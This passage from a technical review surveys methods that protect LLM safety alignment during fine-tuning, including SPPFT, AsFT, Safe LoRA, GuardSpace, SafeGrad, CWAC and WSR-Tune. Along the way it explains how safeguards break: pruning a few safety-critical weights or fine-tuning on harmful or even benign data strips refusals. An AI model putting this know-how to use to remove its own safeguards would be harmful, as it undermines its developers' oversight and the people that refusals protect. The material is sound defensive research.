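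2. To find the boundaries, they multiply the weights of a candidate block by a number above 1 and measure over-refusal, which should rise when they extend the block to another safety layer and fall when they extend it to an unrelated one.

The safety layers run from layer 6 to 12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 6 to 14 in Llama-2-7B-Chat, according to Gahyun Baek's lecture slides on the paper. Base models had no such gap, which suggests that alignment creates it. In tests with harmless, harmful, backdoored and other fine-tuning data, SPPFT led to far fewer harmful replies than full fine-tuning, with similar task performance and less computation.

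In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) reproduced only the first stage, finding the gap in consistent places across ten sets of prompts. They could not reproduce the over-refusal pattern of the second stage, and three sets of prompts did not lead them to a single block of layers. A developer trying SPPFT can therefore find the general area easily, but the exact boundaries are unreliable.

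Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for individual weights instead of layers. They scored each weight $w$ by how much the loss on a set of refusals would change if the weight were zero, using the approximation

$$I(w) = \left| w \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} \right|$$

Multiplying a weight of 0.5 by its gradient of 0.2 gives a score of 0.1. They computed the same score on ordinary instructions and selected the weights that ranked high for safety but not for general ability. Setting these weights to zero, fewer than 3% of the total in Llama-2-7B-Chat, raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90%. Average accuracy on six general tests fell from 58% but stayed above 50%. When they removed the top safety weights without excluding those that also mattered for general ability, accuracy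 dropped to about 35%.

Wei and colleagues tested whether freezing the few weights that seem essential to refusing would preserve refusals. They froze the highest-scoring safety weights and fine-tuned the rest on a few examples from Alpaca. The table shows the attack success rate after fine-tuning.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
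| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing helped only when there were ten examples. With a hundred, the model lost its refusals even when two-thirds of its weights were frozen. Alpaca is ordinary instruction data, so freezing failed without any harmful examples, although Wei and colleagues describe this as a test against fine-tuning attacks. The 94% in the first row is very high for a hundred harmless examples. The training settings may have been aggressive, and the researchers counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success. Freezing might have worked better with gentler training.

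Training can bypass a frozen weight by changing other weights. Suppose a refusal signal passes through two weights in a row, both equal to 1, so that an input of 10 produces a signal of 10. If the developer freezes the second weight and training reduces the first to 0.1, the signal falls to 1. The frozen weight is unchanged, but its input is weaker. Training can also change later layers so that they no longer use its output. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism, which fits Lu, Sha and colleagues' argument about redundancy.

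Freezing did better in a more recent test. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B on a new task and measured the average attack success rate over direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak. The rate was 53.8% with no weights frozen, 34.0% with 10% frozen and 18.4% with half frozen. Freezing can thus reduce the damage, but preventing about two-thirds of it in this test required freezing half the weights. Freezing more weights also leaves less of the model free to learn, which *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) considers an inherent drawback of the approach.

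### Penalising movement away from the alignment direction

The developers of many open-weight models publish both a base version and an aligned version. Subtracting one set of weights from the other gives the change that alignment made:

$$D = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, treat $D$ as a safe direction. Their method, short for Anchoring Safety in Fine-Tuning, splits each update $\Delta W$ into a part along $D$ and a part perpendicular to it, and penalises only the second:

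$$C = D\,(D^\top D)^{-1} D^\top, \qquad L = L_{\text{FT}} + \lambda\,\big\|(I - C)\,\Delta W\big\|^2$$

Here $C$ keeps the part of the update along $D$, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves the update unchanged. In two dimensions, if the safe direction is $(1, 0)$ and the update is $(3, 4)$, the part along the safe direction is $(3, 0)$ and adds no penalty. The remaining part, $(0, 4)$, adds a penalty of $16\lambda$.

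This choice is based on a measurement of how far a model's weights can move before it becomes unsafe. Yang and colleagues shifted the weights of Llama-2, Qwen-2 and Gemma-2 along $D$ and, separately, along the direction in which fine-tuning on harmful examples had moved them. The models stayed safe over distances 13 to 67 times as long along $D$ as in the harmful direction. Yang and colleagues describe the safe region as a "narrow safety basin", long along $D$ and thin in the harmful direction.

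The main experiments used 1,000 fine-tuning examples, 10% of which were harmful. The table gives the attack success rate followed by task accuracy. Safe LoRA is a related method that works after training.

| Model and task | Standard | Lisa | Safe LoRA | AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, news topics | 17.6% / 84.3 | 16.8% / 81.8 | 5.6% / 81.2 | 4.0% / 84.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, sentiment | 48.0% / 94.5 | 5.6% / 93.6 | 11.2% / 89.2 | 6.0% / 93.3 |
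| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 56.0% / 23.8 | 16.0% / 19.4 | 36.0% / 23.6 | 14.4% / 26.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, news topics | 73.6% / 90.3 | 19.6% / 88.1 | 26.4% / 87.8 | 15.2% / 92.3 |

AsFT usually had the lowest attack success rate and lost little or no accuracy. It also remained effective as the proportion of harmful training data rose. With 20% harmful data, the attack success rate on news topics was 46.8% with standard training, 20.0% with Safe LoRA and 6.0% with AsFT. A developer without access to the base model can estimate a harmful direction from harmful data and steer updates away from that instead. This version was weaker, with an average attack success rate of 9.0% over several dataset sizes, compared with 3.2% for the normal version and 14.8% for standard training.

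*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the same difference matrix two years earlier. The method leaves training unchanged. Afterwards, it compares each layer's LoRA update with its projection $C\,\Delta W$ and replaces the update with the projection if their cosine similarity falls below a threshold. Projection was needed in about 11% of layers for Llama-2-7B-Chat and up to 35% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. This step requires no data or further training, but it may reduce task performance because training did not account for it. Yang and colleagues suggest that projecting only some layers disrupts features that the layers had learned together.

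Both methods perform well in these tests, but the formula for $C$ does not explain why. Yang and colleagues measured a cosine of about 0.0006 between $D$ and the harmful updates. If $D$ is one direction in the space of all weights, this means that more than 99.9999% of a harmful update's squared length is perpendicular to $D$, so AsFT's penalty would be almost identical to a penalty on distance from the starting weights. $D$ could instead be a separate square matrix for each layer. If that matrix has full rank, as differences between trained matrices usually do, $C$ equals the identity, so AsFT's penalty is always zero and Safe LoRA changes nothing.

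Safe LoRA has a faster version that avoids this problem. It uses

$$C = \frac{D D^\top}{\|D\|_F}$$

where $\|D\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This is not a true projection. It enlarges the parts of an update that lie along the strongest directions of $D$ relative to those along the weak ones. Computing it takes about 9 milliseconds per layer instead of 2.2 seconds, and it worked slightly better. After fine-tuning on 100 purely harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 1.06 for harmfulness on a scale of 1 to 5, against 1.18 with the exact formula, and its MT-Bench score was 6.34 against 5.96. The exact version evidently did something as well, so either the difference matrices lacked full rank or rounding errors played a part.

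The near-zero cosine, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign that harmful updates avoid the alignment direction, is also weaker evidence than it looks. Unrelated directions in a very large space are nearly always close to perpendicular. For two random directions in the space of a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the cosine is typically about 0.0002. The same fact explains why, in one of their control experiments, penalising movement along $D$ left the attack success rate high at every strength, since there was almost no movement along $D$ to penalise. A more informative control would replace $D$ with a random matrix of the same size and test whether the protection disappeared.

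### Updates that have no effect on harmful requests

The weight difference $D$ combines the effects of safety training with those of everything else that turns a base model into an assistant. Another way to choose the forbidden directions is to examine what the model computes when given harmful requests. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called GuardSpace, which uses the null space, an idea from linear algebra.

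A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$. Suppose the columns of $X$ are the inputs that the layer receives while the aligned model reads a sample of harmful prompts. If an update $\Delta W$ satisfies $\Delta W X = 0$, then

$$(W + \Delta W)X = WX$$

and the layer's output on those prompts is unchanged, however large the update is. To guarantee this, GuardSpace computes $C = XX^\top$ and finds its eigenvectors, the directions that $C$ only stretches or shrinks. (This $C$ has nothing to do with AsFT's.) An eigenvalue of zero marks a direction that the harmful prompts never use. Placing these eigenvectors side by side in a matrix $\hat Q$ gives the projector

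$$P = \hat Q \hat Q^\top, \qquad PX = 0$$

During fine-tuning, the layer multiplies its input by $(W' + BAP)$, where $W'$ is frozen and $A$ and $B$ are trainable LoRA matrices. On the sampled prompts, $BAPX$ is zero for any $A$ and $B$.

For example, suppose a layer has two inputs and every sampled harmful prompt gives it a multiple of $(1, 0)$. The projector sets the first number to zero and keeps the second. A harmful prompt with input $(2, 0)$ becomes $(0, 0)$, so the update cannot affect it. A task prompt with input $(1, 3)$ becomes $(0, 3)$, so the model can still learn from it. But a new harmful prompt with input $(2, 1)$ becomes $(0, 1)$, so the update can change the response to it. Protection against new harmful prompts therefore depends on whether their inputs lie in the same directions as those in the sample.

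If every trainable layer has such a projector, the whole network's output on a sampled prompt is unchanged. The first layer's output stays the same, so the second layer receives its original input and its output stays the same too, and so on through the last layer. As with SBR, though, this directly protects only the first token of each reply.

GuardSpace also changes LoRA's starting values. It uses a singular value decomposition of $WC$ to split each original weight matrix into components and rank them by how much they contribute on harmful prompts. It freezes the components that contribute most and uses the $r$ that contribute least to initialise $A$ and $B$. Training begins from parts of the model that matter little for refusals but already contain something useful, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues say helps the model learn the task.

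On mathematics, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an attack success rate of 3.6% and an accuracy of 28.0% with GuardSpace, compared with 14.4% and 26.0% with AsFT. Across mathematics, sentiment and news topics, the average attack success rate was 2.4% with GuardSpace and 8.1% with AsFT, and the average accuracy was 69.8% and 67.9% respectively. The AsFT figures are identical to those in Yang and colleagues' paper, so some of the gap may come from the set-up if GuardSpace's experiments did not match theirs exactly.

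The exact null space may be empty. A layer with 4,096 inputs has at most 4,096 independent directions, and a few hundred prompts contain more tokens than that, so they could use every direction at least slightly. A program must then treat small eigenvalues as zero. A higher cut-off leaves more directions free for learning but allows small changes on harmful prompts. Fortunately, a few directions dominated when Kim, Won and colleagues measured inputs to the layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful requests and refusals. The eigenvalues fell quickly after the largest ones.

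### Removing conflicts between gradients

The methods above choose their protected weights or directions before training and keep them fixed. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, recalculate theirs at every step. The provider of a fine-tuning service keeps a small set of safety examples, and the program computes two gradients: $g_{\text{user}}$ from a batch of the user's data and $g_{\text{safe}}$ from a batch of safety examples. If the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, a step that improves the task will make safety worse. The program checks for this by multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding up the results. When the total, $g_{\text{user}} \cdot g_{\text{safe}}$, is negative, it removes the part of the task gradient that opposes safety:

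$$g'_{\text{user}} = g_{\text{user}} - \frac{g_{\text{user}} \cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\|g_{\text{safe}}\|^2}\, g_{\text{safe}}$$

Take a model with two weights, a task gradient of $(1, -1)$ and a safety gradient of $(0, 1)$. The product is $1 \times 0 + (-1) \times 1 = -1$, so the gradients conflict. The squared length of the safety gradient is 1, and the formula gives

$$g'_{\text{user}} = (1, -1) - \frac{-1}{1}\,(0, 1) = (1, 0)$$

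The method keeps the part of the task gradient that concerns the first weight and discards the part that would have undone safety through the second. If the task and safety gradients don't conflict, it leaves the task gradient unchanged. In either case, it then adds $\rho$ times the safety gradient. With $\rho = 1$, the combined gradient in the example is $(1, 1)$.

Adding the two original gradients without the projection would give $(1, 0)$, which is also harmless. The difference appears when the user's data pulls harder. With a task gradient of $(1, -3)$, plain addition gives $(1, -2)$, and a step against that gradient increases the safety loss. SafeGrad still arrives at $(1, 1)$. For a small step of size $\alpha$, the safety loss changes by approximately

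$$-\alpha\, g_{\text{safe}} \cdot \left(g'_{\text{user}} + \rho\, g_{\text{safe}}\right) \le -\alpha\rho\,\|g_{\text{safe}}\|^2$$

so it falls however strongly the task gradient opposes it.

Yi and colleagues measured this conflict in practice. With clean data, the cosine between the two gradients was 0.02, so they hardly conflicted. The cosine fell to −0.05 when 25% of the data was harmful and to −0.16 when all of it was. Even then, the projection removes less than 3% of the task gradient's squared length, which helps explain why the method reduces accuracy so little.

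The main comparison used Gemma-3-4B, a sentiment task and 100 safety examples:

| Method | Attack success rate, 5% harmful data | Attack success rate, 25% harmful data | Average task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.9% | 53.8% | 94.3% |
| Plain mixing of safety data | 3.1% | 37.5% | 94.2% |
| Lisa | 13.1% | 44.5% | 94.1% |
| Secret prompt | 5.0% | 22.5% | 93.6% |
| Safety prompt only in deployment | 3.7% | 19.7% | 93.4% |
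| SafeGrad | 3.3% | 4.2% | 93.7% |

At a harmful ratio of 5%, plain mixing did as well as SafeGrad with much simpler code. SafeGrad did better at higher ratios, where the attack success rate rose with every other method. The projection may not account for all of this advantage, because SafeGrad also replaces the usual loss on written refusals with the KL divergence from the original model on the safety examples. The safety examples, harmful training examples and test requests also all came from one collection, which probably helps the protection carry over.

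The formula's guarantee is weaker in a real run. It applies only to the sampled safety batch, not to all harmful requests. It also assumes that each step goes directly against the combined gradient, but Yi and colleagues used AdamW, a common training algorithm that rescales the step for each weight and carries over some of the previous steps. As with the position-based constraint, the first step is unprotected because the gradient of the KL divergence is zero until the weights change, so a warm-up would probably help here too.

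### Constraining weights and activations together

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, argue that limiting either the weights or the activations (the internal states that pass between layers) leaves a way round. A layer's output depends on its weights $W$ and its input activation $h$. If fine-tuning changes both slightly, the change in the product $Wh$ is approximately

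$$\Delta(Wh) \approx W_0\,\Delta h + \Delta W\, h_0$$

where $W_0$ and $h_0$ are the values before fine-tuning. A constraint that keeps $\Delta W$ near zero removes the second term but not the first. The layer's own weights are intact, yet a changed input still leads to a changed output, as in the example of the frozen weight. A constraint that keeps $\Delta h$ near zero removes the first term but not the second. It also holds only for the prompts on which the program measures it, so the altered weights may respond quite differently to a new harmful request.

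With a weight of 2 and an input of 3, for example, the output is 6. Fixing only one of them is not enough to keep it at 6, because the output drops to 2 if the weight stays at 2 but the input falls to 1, and to 1.5 if the input stays at 3 but the weight falls to 0.5.

Their method, Coupled Weight and Activation Constraints (CWAC), constrains the weights with a null-space projector like GuardSpace's, but applies it to the gradients of one matrix in each layer and treats eigenvalues below a small threshold as zero. It constrains the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents an internal state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Peng and colleagues train the autoencoder on about 100 million tokens, 70% of them from harmful prompts that the aligned model refuses. At every step of fine-tuning, CWAC runs a batch of harmful prompts through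 the model and penalises the squared change in the safety-related features. Constraining only these features should leave the model freer to learn than constraining the whole internal state.

Peng and colleagues report that CWAC had the lowest attack success rates of the methods they compared on four models, even when a high proportion of the fine-tuning data was harmful, and that it lost little accuracy. But it is one of the more demanding methods to set up, because the developer needs harmful prompts, a projector for each layer and an autoencoder trained for the specific model.

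The argument for coupling holds for a single layer but is weaker for a whole network. A layer's input changes only if earlier weights change. If a null-space projector covers every trainable matrix, the inputs on the sampled harmful prompts cannot change, and the first term disappears without a separate constraint. Coupling is more useful when the projector covers only some of the matrices, as in CWAC, or when the null space is approximate and small errors build up from layer to layer. Neither constraint guarantees protection against harmful requests outside the sample, but Peng and colleagues' results suggest that two partial protections generalise better than one.

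### Whether safety has directions of its own

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption behind many of these methods on five Llama and Qwen models. They built two candidate safety subspaces, where a subspace is the set of all combinations of some chosen directions. For the first, they took the difference between the base and aligned weights, as AsFT and Safe LoRA do, and kept its strongest directions. For the second, they trained base models only on safe responses.

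The first experiment fine-tuned separate copies of each model on mathematics and on harmful answers, then kept only the part of each update that lay in the candidate subspace. Both kinds of update had the same share of their squared length there, and the subspace preserved more of both the mathematical improvement and the harmfulness than the same number of random directions did. If the subspace were specific to safety, useful and harmful updates should have behaved differently in it.

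The second experiment used a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful data. Removing the alignment directions from the resulting update made the model less harmful, but no faster than removing random directions did, and it reduced mathematical accuracy more. Keeping only the alignment directions did not make the update safe either. For Qwen2.5-7B, the part of the update in the strongest quarter of these directions gave a harmfulness score of 1.56 on a 1-to-5 scale, compared with 1.40 for a random quarter. Accuracy was 75% in both cases. This casts doubt on AsFT's assumption that movement along the alignment direction is safe.

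Ponkshe and colleagues then looked for another set of directions that might separate safety from other behaviour. If one existed, alignment and harmful fine-tuning should both act on it, in opposite ways. But the strongest overlap was between the useful and the harmful updates. The models' internal states gave no clearer separation, since two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently share more directions with each other than with mathematics problems. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the strongest directions are those in which any training has a large effect, and that filtering them limits how much a model changes, whether for better or worse.

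Li, Su and colleagues reasoned that if a model has a definite safety region, different collections of harmful prompts should identify the same one. They applied three methods for locating important weights or neurons to ten datasets each, then divided the number of components that appeared in all ten results by the number that appeared in any, so a perfect match would score 1. Most scores were between 0.28 and 0.72, and one was 0.01. The scores fell sharply after they excluded components that also mattered for ordinary instructions, for example from 0.58 to 0.19 for neurons in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

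Those scores show that the regions are unstable, but not that they are arbitrary. Ten random selections of 5% of a model's weights would have almost no weights in common, so a score of 0.3 implies a sizeable shared core with uncertain edges. Li, Su and colleagues likewise suggest that a safety region might be a rough area without a precise boundary, and say that their results do not refute the protection these methods have achieved in particular settings.

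One reply to the critics is that a direction can be useful for protection without being exclusive to safety. Ponkshe and colleagues themselves see potential in constraining high-impact directions. They also edited updates after training had finished, whereas AsFT and GuardSpace restrict the model while it learns. A model constrained from the start may find a different way to do the task, which editing an unconstrained update afterwards would not reveal. GuardSpace's higher accuracy on mathematics suggests that this can happen. SafeGrad depends on a weaker assumption than a fixed subspace, which is that the safety gradient at each step is a fair guide to what would harm refusals. Peng and colleagues accept that safety is not linearly distinct and give this as a reason for constraining activations as well as weights.

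Kim, Won and colleagues also accept part of the criticism, but they attribute the problem to freezing individual weights. They argue that safety is spread over so many weights that freezing some still lets training change the rest. Suppose a refusal depends on the sum of two weights, both equal to 1, and the new task needs the first to exceed the second by 1. Freezing the first weight forces training to lower the second to 0, which reduces the sum from 2 to 1. Freezing the sum instead lets training reach 1.5 and 0.5, which satisfies the task and preserves the refusal.

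Their method, WSR-Tune, finds such combinations from the model's activations on harmful requests paired with refusals. As in GuardSpace, it computes the eigenvectors of $XX^\top$, but it then uses all of them, as the columns of a matrix $U$, to rewrite each weight matrix:

$$\widetilde W = W U$$

The rewritten matrix contains the same information, because multiplying by $U^\top$ recovers the original. The program measures how sensitive the loss on the refusals is to each entry of $\widetilde W$, freezes the most sensitive entries and trains the others. Freezing 10% of the entries gave an average attack success rate of 14.7%, compared with 34.0% for freezing 10% of the ordinary weights and 18.4% for freezing half of them.

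This result shows that the choice of directions matters. The freezing methods that failed in Wei and colleagues' experiment protected individual weights, and Ponkshe and colleagues took their candidate subspaces from differences between weights. GuardSpace, CWAC and WSR-Tune all choose their directions from what the model computes on harmful requests, which is closer to the behaviour that a developer wants to keep. The result does not show that safety and ability are fully separable, because 14.7% is still a substantial rate and the test included jailbreaks that might have worked before fine-tuning.

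## Setting the strength of the constraint

Nearly every method that limits change has a setting for how strict it is, such as the weight $\lambda$ of a penalty or the share of weights that the developer freezes. The model loses its refusals if the limit is too weak and does not learn the task if it is too strong. A good value for one method can't be used to choose the value for another, because the penalties measure different things. Wang and colleagues, for example, set the weight to 3 for PACT, 0.1 for the uniform KL penalty, and 50 for SBR.

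### The trade-off in one dimension

Suppose a model has a single weight $w$. The aligned model has $w = 0$, the task loss is lowest at $w = 1$, and a penalty pulls the weight back towards 0:

$$L(w) = \frac{(w-1)^2}{2} + \lambda\,\frac{w^2}{2}$$

At the lowest point the slope is zero, so $(w - 1) + \lambda w = 0$, which gives

$$w = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

| λ | Final weight | Remaining task loss | Distance cost, $w^2/2$ |
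|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.004 | 0.413 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.413 | 0.004 |

A weak constraint barely reduces what the model learns. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.1 cuts the distance cost by 17%, while fine-tuning still removes more than 99% of the initial task loss of 0.5. But raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 loses most of what the model had learned.

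The best $\lambda$ also depends on the data. If the task loss is $a$ times as steep, the final weight is $a/(a+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 1$, raising $a$ from 1 to 10 moves the final weight from 0.5 to 0.91, so a penalty that held the model halfway on one dataset barely restrains it on another. A provider that uses one value of $\lambda$ for every customer will protect some models much better than others.

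### What the example leaves out

With only one weight, any change that improves the task also reduces safety. A real model has billions of weights, and the two aims need not conflict in every direction. Suppose the task depends only on one weight, $w_1$, and refusals depend only on another, $w_2$. The model can then learn the task completely with $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$. A penalty on both weights would still hold $w_1$ at $1/(1+\lambda)$, which reduces utility without making the model any safer. A penalty on $w_2$ alone would not reduce utility.

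Yi and colleagues found almost no conflict between task and safety gradients on clean data. This does not establish that benign fine-tuning is close to the ideal case, because a gradient describes only the slope at the model's current position. In the one-weight example, the penalty's gradient is zero at the start, so the two aims seem not to conflict until the weight has moved. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned models on the benign examples with the most gradient conflict, on those with the least and on random ones, and all three sets damaged safety to a similar degree. Gradient conflict can cause the damage, but safety can also degrade when there is little conflict.

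The example also assumes that safety is equally sensitive to changes in the weights throughout the run. Guo and colleagues estimated this sensitivity for a model's refusals and for its answers to science questions. In one matrix of the final layer, the sensitivity of refusals rose 11.2-fold after training on 100 benign examples, compared with 1.2-fold for the science answers. If this is typical, the same weight change damages safety more later in the run, and a fixed penalty on weight distance may become too weak.

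The formula gives the weight only at the end of a run long enough to reach the lowest point. With a learning rate of 0.1, five steps take the weight to 0.41 without a penalty and to 0.40 with $\lambda = 0.1$. In a short run with a low learning rate, the training settings already limit how far the weight moves, so a weak penalty adds little. This fits Kim and colleagues' view that poor settings cause much of the damage from benign data.

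### What the theory proves

In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen and colleagues derive bounds that apply to models with any number of weights. They define the safety gap $G_s$ as the fine-tuned model's average loss on the original alignment data minus the lowest average loss that any model could reach. The capability gap $G_f$ is the same quantity for the task data. They analyse two constraints, one on the loss and one on the weights.

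The loss constraint limits the model's average loss on a safety dataset, which usually has to stand in for alignment data that the developer cannot get. Chen and colleagues enforce it with a penalty of weight $\lambda$ and show that

$$G_s = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\lambda}\right) + \text{mismatch}$$

The first term shrinks at least as fast as $1/\lambda$. The mismatch grows as the prompts and answers in the stand-in dataset differ more from those in the original alignment data. Strengthening the penalty does not reduce this mismatch, so it cannot make up for unsuitable safety data.

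For the task, the bound is

$$G_f \le \lambda \sum_{x\,\in\,\text{both}} \hat D(x)\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(\hat\mu(x)\,\|\,\mu_f(x)\big)$$

The sum runs over prompts that occur in both datasets. Here $\hat D(x)$ is the prompt's share of the safety data, $\hat\mu(x)$ is the distribution of safe answers to it, and $\mu_f(x)$ is the distribution of task answers. If a tenth of the safety prompts also occur in the task data, and the divergence between the two answer distributions is 2 for each of them, the capability gap is at most $0.2\lambda$. If the datasets share no prompts, the bound is zero for every $\lambda$, so the penalty causes no capability gap.

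That last result depends on strong assumptions. Chen and colleagues assume that log-probabilities are bounded, that the model can represent each target distribution, and that training finds the best possible solution. Their proof also compares the trained model with one that gives task answers to task prompts and safe answers to everything else, so it requires a single set of weights that can do both perfectly. But interference within shared weights is the usual explanation for why benign fine-tuning weakens refusals, so the theorem leaves out the main practical difficulty. Read strictly, "overlap" also means identical prompts, which two real datasets rarely share. Harmful fine-tuning comes closest to the case the formula describes, because the user's data and the safety data then give opposite answers to the same kind of request.

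The second constraint keeps the weights within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the aligned model's weights $\theta_0$. If the average loss on the alignment data changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance in that region, then

$$G_s \le G_s(\theta_0) + K\varepsilon$$

With $K = 3$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the safety gap is guaranteed to grow by at most 0.3, but a developer has no easy way to find $K$ for a large model.

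The matching bound on capability has a flaw. Let $g$ be the task gradient at the aligned model and $M$ a limit on how quickly that gradient can change. The published result is

$$G_f \le G_f(\theta_0) - \frac{\|g\|^2}{2M}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ does not appear at all, as if a tight limit cost no more than a loose one. The proof relies on a step of length $\|g\|/M$, which a tight limit forbids. In the one-weight example, $G_f(\theta_0)$ is 0.5 and both $\|g\|$ and $M$ are 1, so the formula gives a capability gap of zero. But a model that may move only 0.5 from its start ends with a gap of 0.125. When $\varepsilon$ is shorter than the step, an earlier line of the same proof yields a correct bound:

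$$G_f \le G_f(\theta_0) - \varepsilon\|g\| + \frac{M\varepsilon^2}{2}$$

In the example this gives exactly 0.125, and it rises towards 0.5 as the limit tightens.

All four theorems give upper bounds on how large a loss could be under their assumptions, and none of them proves that a particular run must lose anything. A bound of $0.2\lambda$ rises when the developer strengthens the penalty, but the actual capability gap could stay at zero. Proving that a trade-off is unavoidable would require a lower bound, and the paper contains none, despite the word "fundamental" in its title.

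Chen and colleagues found a trade-off in their experiments, though they measured safety by the loss on Orca, a general instruction dataset, rather than by refusals. They trained the Llama-2-7B base model on Orca, then fine-tuned it on other datasets with $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.9. Stronger penalties preserved performance on Orca better but left a larger capability gap. The gap was smallest after fine-tuning on code changes, which have little in common with Orca's prompts, and larger after fine-tuning on Alpaca, whose prompts resemble Orca's.

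The choice of stand-in data mattered too. Two versions of Alpaca have the same prompts, but GPT-4 wrote the answers in one, as it did for Orca. That version preserved performance on Orca better at every strength. Limiting the distance between weights also preserved it but restricted learning more than the loss penalty did. These results fit the theory's predictions about forgetting in general, but it is not yet known whether refusals follow the same pattern.

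### Setting a limit instead of a weight

A developer rarely cares about $\lambda$ itself. What matters is how much loss of safety is acceptable, and a training program can take that limit as its input and work out the strength. The usual approach adjusts $\lambda$ during training:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\text{damage} - \text{limit})\big)$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. The strength rises while the damage exceeds the limit and falls when there is room to spare. In the one-weight example, a limit of $w \le 0.5$ leads to $\lambda = 1$ on the ordinary task and $\lambda = 10$ on the task that is ten times as steep, without any tuning.

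Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, give each training example its own multiplier, so that a good average cannot mask failures on a few difficult prompts. In their safety experiment, the model had to give a refusal at least a minimum probability on every harmful prompt and at most a maximum probability on every harmless one, so training also limited over-refusal. When every limit is strict, one mislabelled prompt can distort the whole run, so the method can relax individual limits in exchange for a penalty. In tests on small language models, it reduced the worst violations and largely preserved task performance.

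Averages can hide a great deal. Suppose fine-tuning raises the loss on 5 of 100 written refusals by 2.0 and lowers it by 0.1 on the other 95. The average change is only 0.005, although the model may now answer five kinds of harmful request. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, therefore limit the share of safety examples that get worse by more than a threshold $\tau$. If $\Delta_i$ is the rise in loss on example $i$, they require that

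$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(1+\beta(\Delta_i-\tau),\,0\big)\ \le\ \alpha$$

The sum is a smoother substitute for counting the examples above the threshold, and $\alpha$ is the share of examples that the developer will allow above it. At each step, if the ordinary update would break this limit, the program adds the smallest correction that prevents it.

In the main experiments, $\tau$ was 0.1, $\beta$ was 10 and $\alpha$ was 0.05. With these values, the expression inside the sum simplifies to $\max(10\Delta_i, 0)$, so the condition only requires an average rise of at most 0.005, counting improvements as zero. The tested version therefore does limit an average, very strictly, but gains on some prompts cannot cancel losses on others. In the example of the five bad prompts, this average is 0.1, twenty times the limit.

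Entesari and Fazlyab first gave each model extra safety training and then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful. The table shows results for Qwen-3.5-4B on school mathematics, and those for the fine-tuning methods are averages over three runs.

| Model | Harmful replies | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 43.0% | 28.0% |
| After extra safety training | 35.0% | 17.0% |
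| Ordinary fine-tuning | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| SafeGrad | 49.5% | 54.2% |
| AsFT | 34.8% | 13.8% |
| Safe LoRA | 35.8% | 13.5% |
| Limit on safety examples | 36.0% | 26.7% |

AsFT and Safe LoRA kept harmful replies at the level reached after safety training, but accuracy fell below its starting point, so these models were safe largely because they had not learned the task. The limit kept the harm about as low and gained almost ten points of accuracy. Its accuracy was still no better than the original chat model's and varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 11 points.

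Like DER, the method preserves the starting model's faults. For Llama-3.1-8B, the extra safety training had raised the share of harmful replies from 55.3% to 78.6%, and the limit kept it near that level. The method also roughly doubles the time per training step.

### Letting a critic set the strength

The methods above apply one limit to the whole dataset. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) instead vary the strength from batch to batch, an approach they call adaptive regularisation. A critic estimates how risky each batch is, and the pull towards the reference model rises with that estimate. In outline, the loss for batch $b$ is

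$$L_b(\theta) = L_{\text{FT},b}(\theta) + \lambda(r_b)\,D_{\text{KL},b}$$

where $r_b$ is the risk score, $\lambda(r_b)$ increases with it, and $D_{\text{KL},b}$ is the divergence from the reference model on that batch. Low-risk batches train almost normally.

Goel and colleagues tried two critics. One is a judging model that reads the training examples and scores how harmful they are. The other is a small classifier that looks for harmful intent in the model's internal activations before the model generates a reply, which takes less compute than running a second language model. With either critic, attack success rates were lower than after ordinary fine-tuning, and the models still performed well on their tasks. *Alignment-Aware Model Adaptation via Feedback-Guided Optimization* (Bhatt, Chinchure and colleagues, 2026) takes a related approach, with an adaptive gate between the task objective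 and feedback from an external alignment signal.

The protection depends on how accurately the critic scores each batch. If it gives a harmful batch a low score, the model trains on that batch with almost no constraint, while a high score on a harmless batch makes the model learn too little from it. These false alarms are likely to cluster in subjects such as medicine or computer security, so a customer in one of those fields could end up with a poorly trained model.

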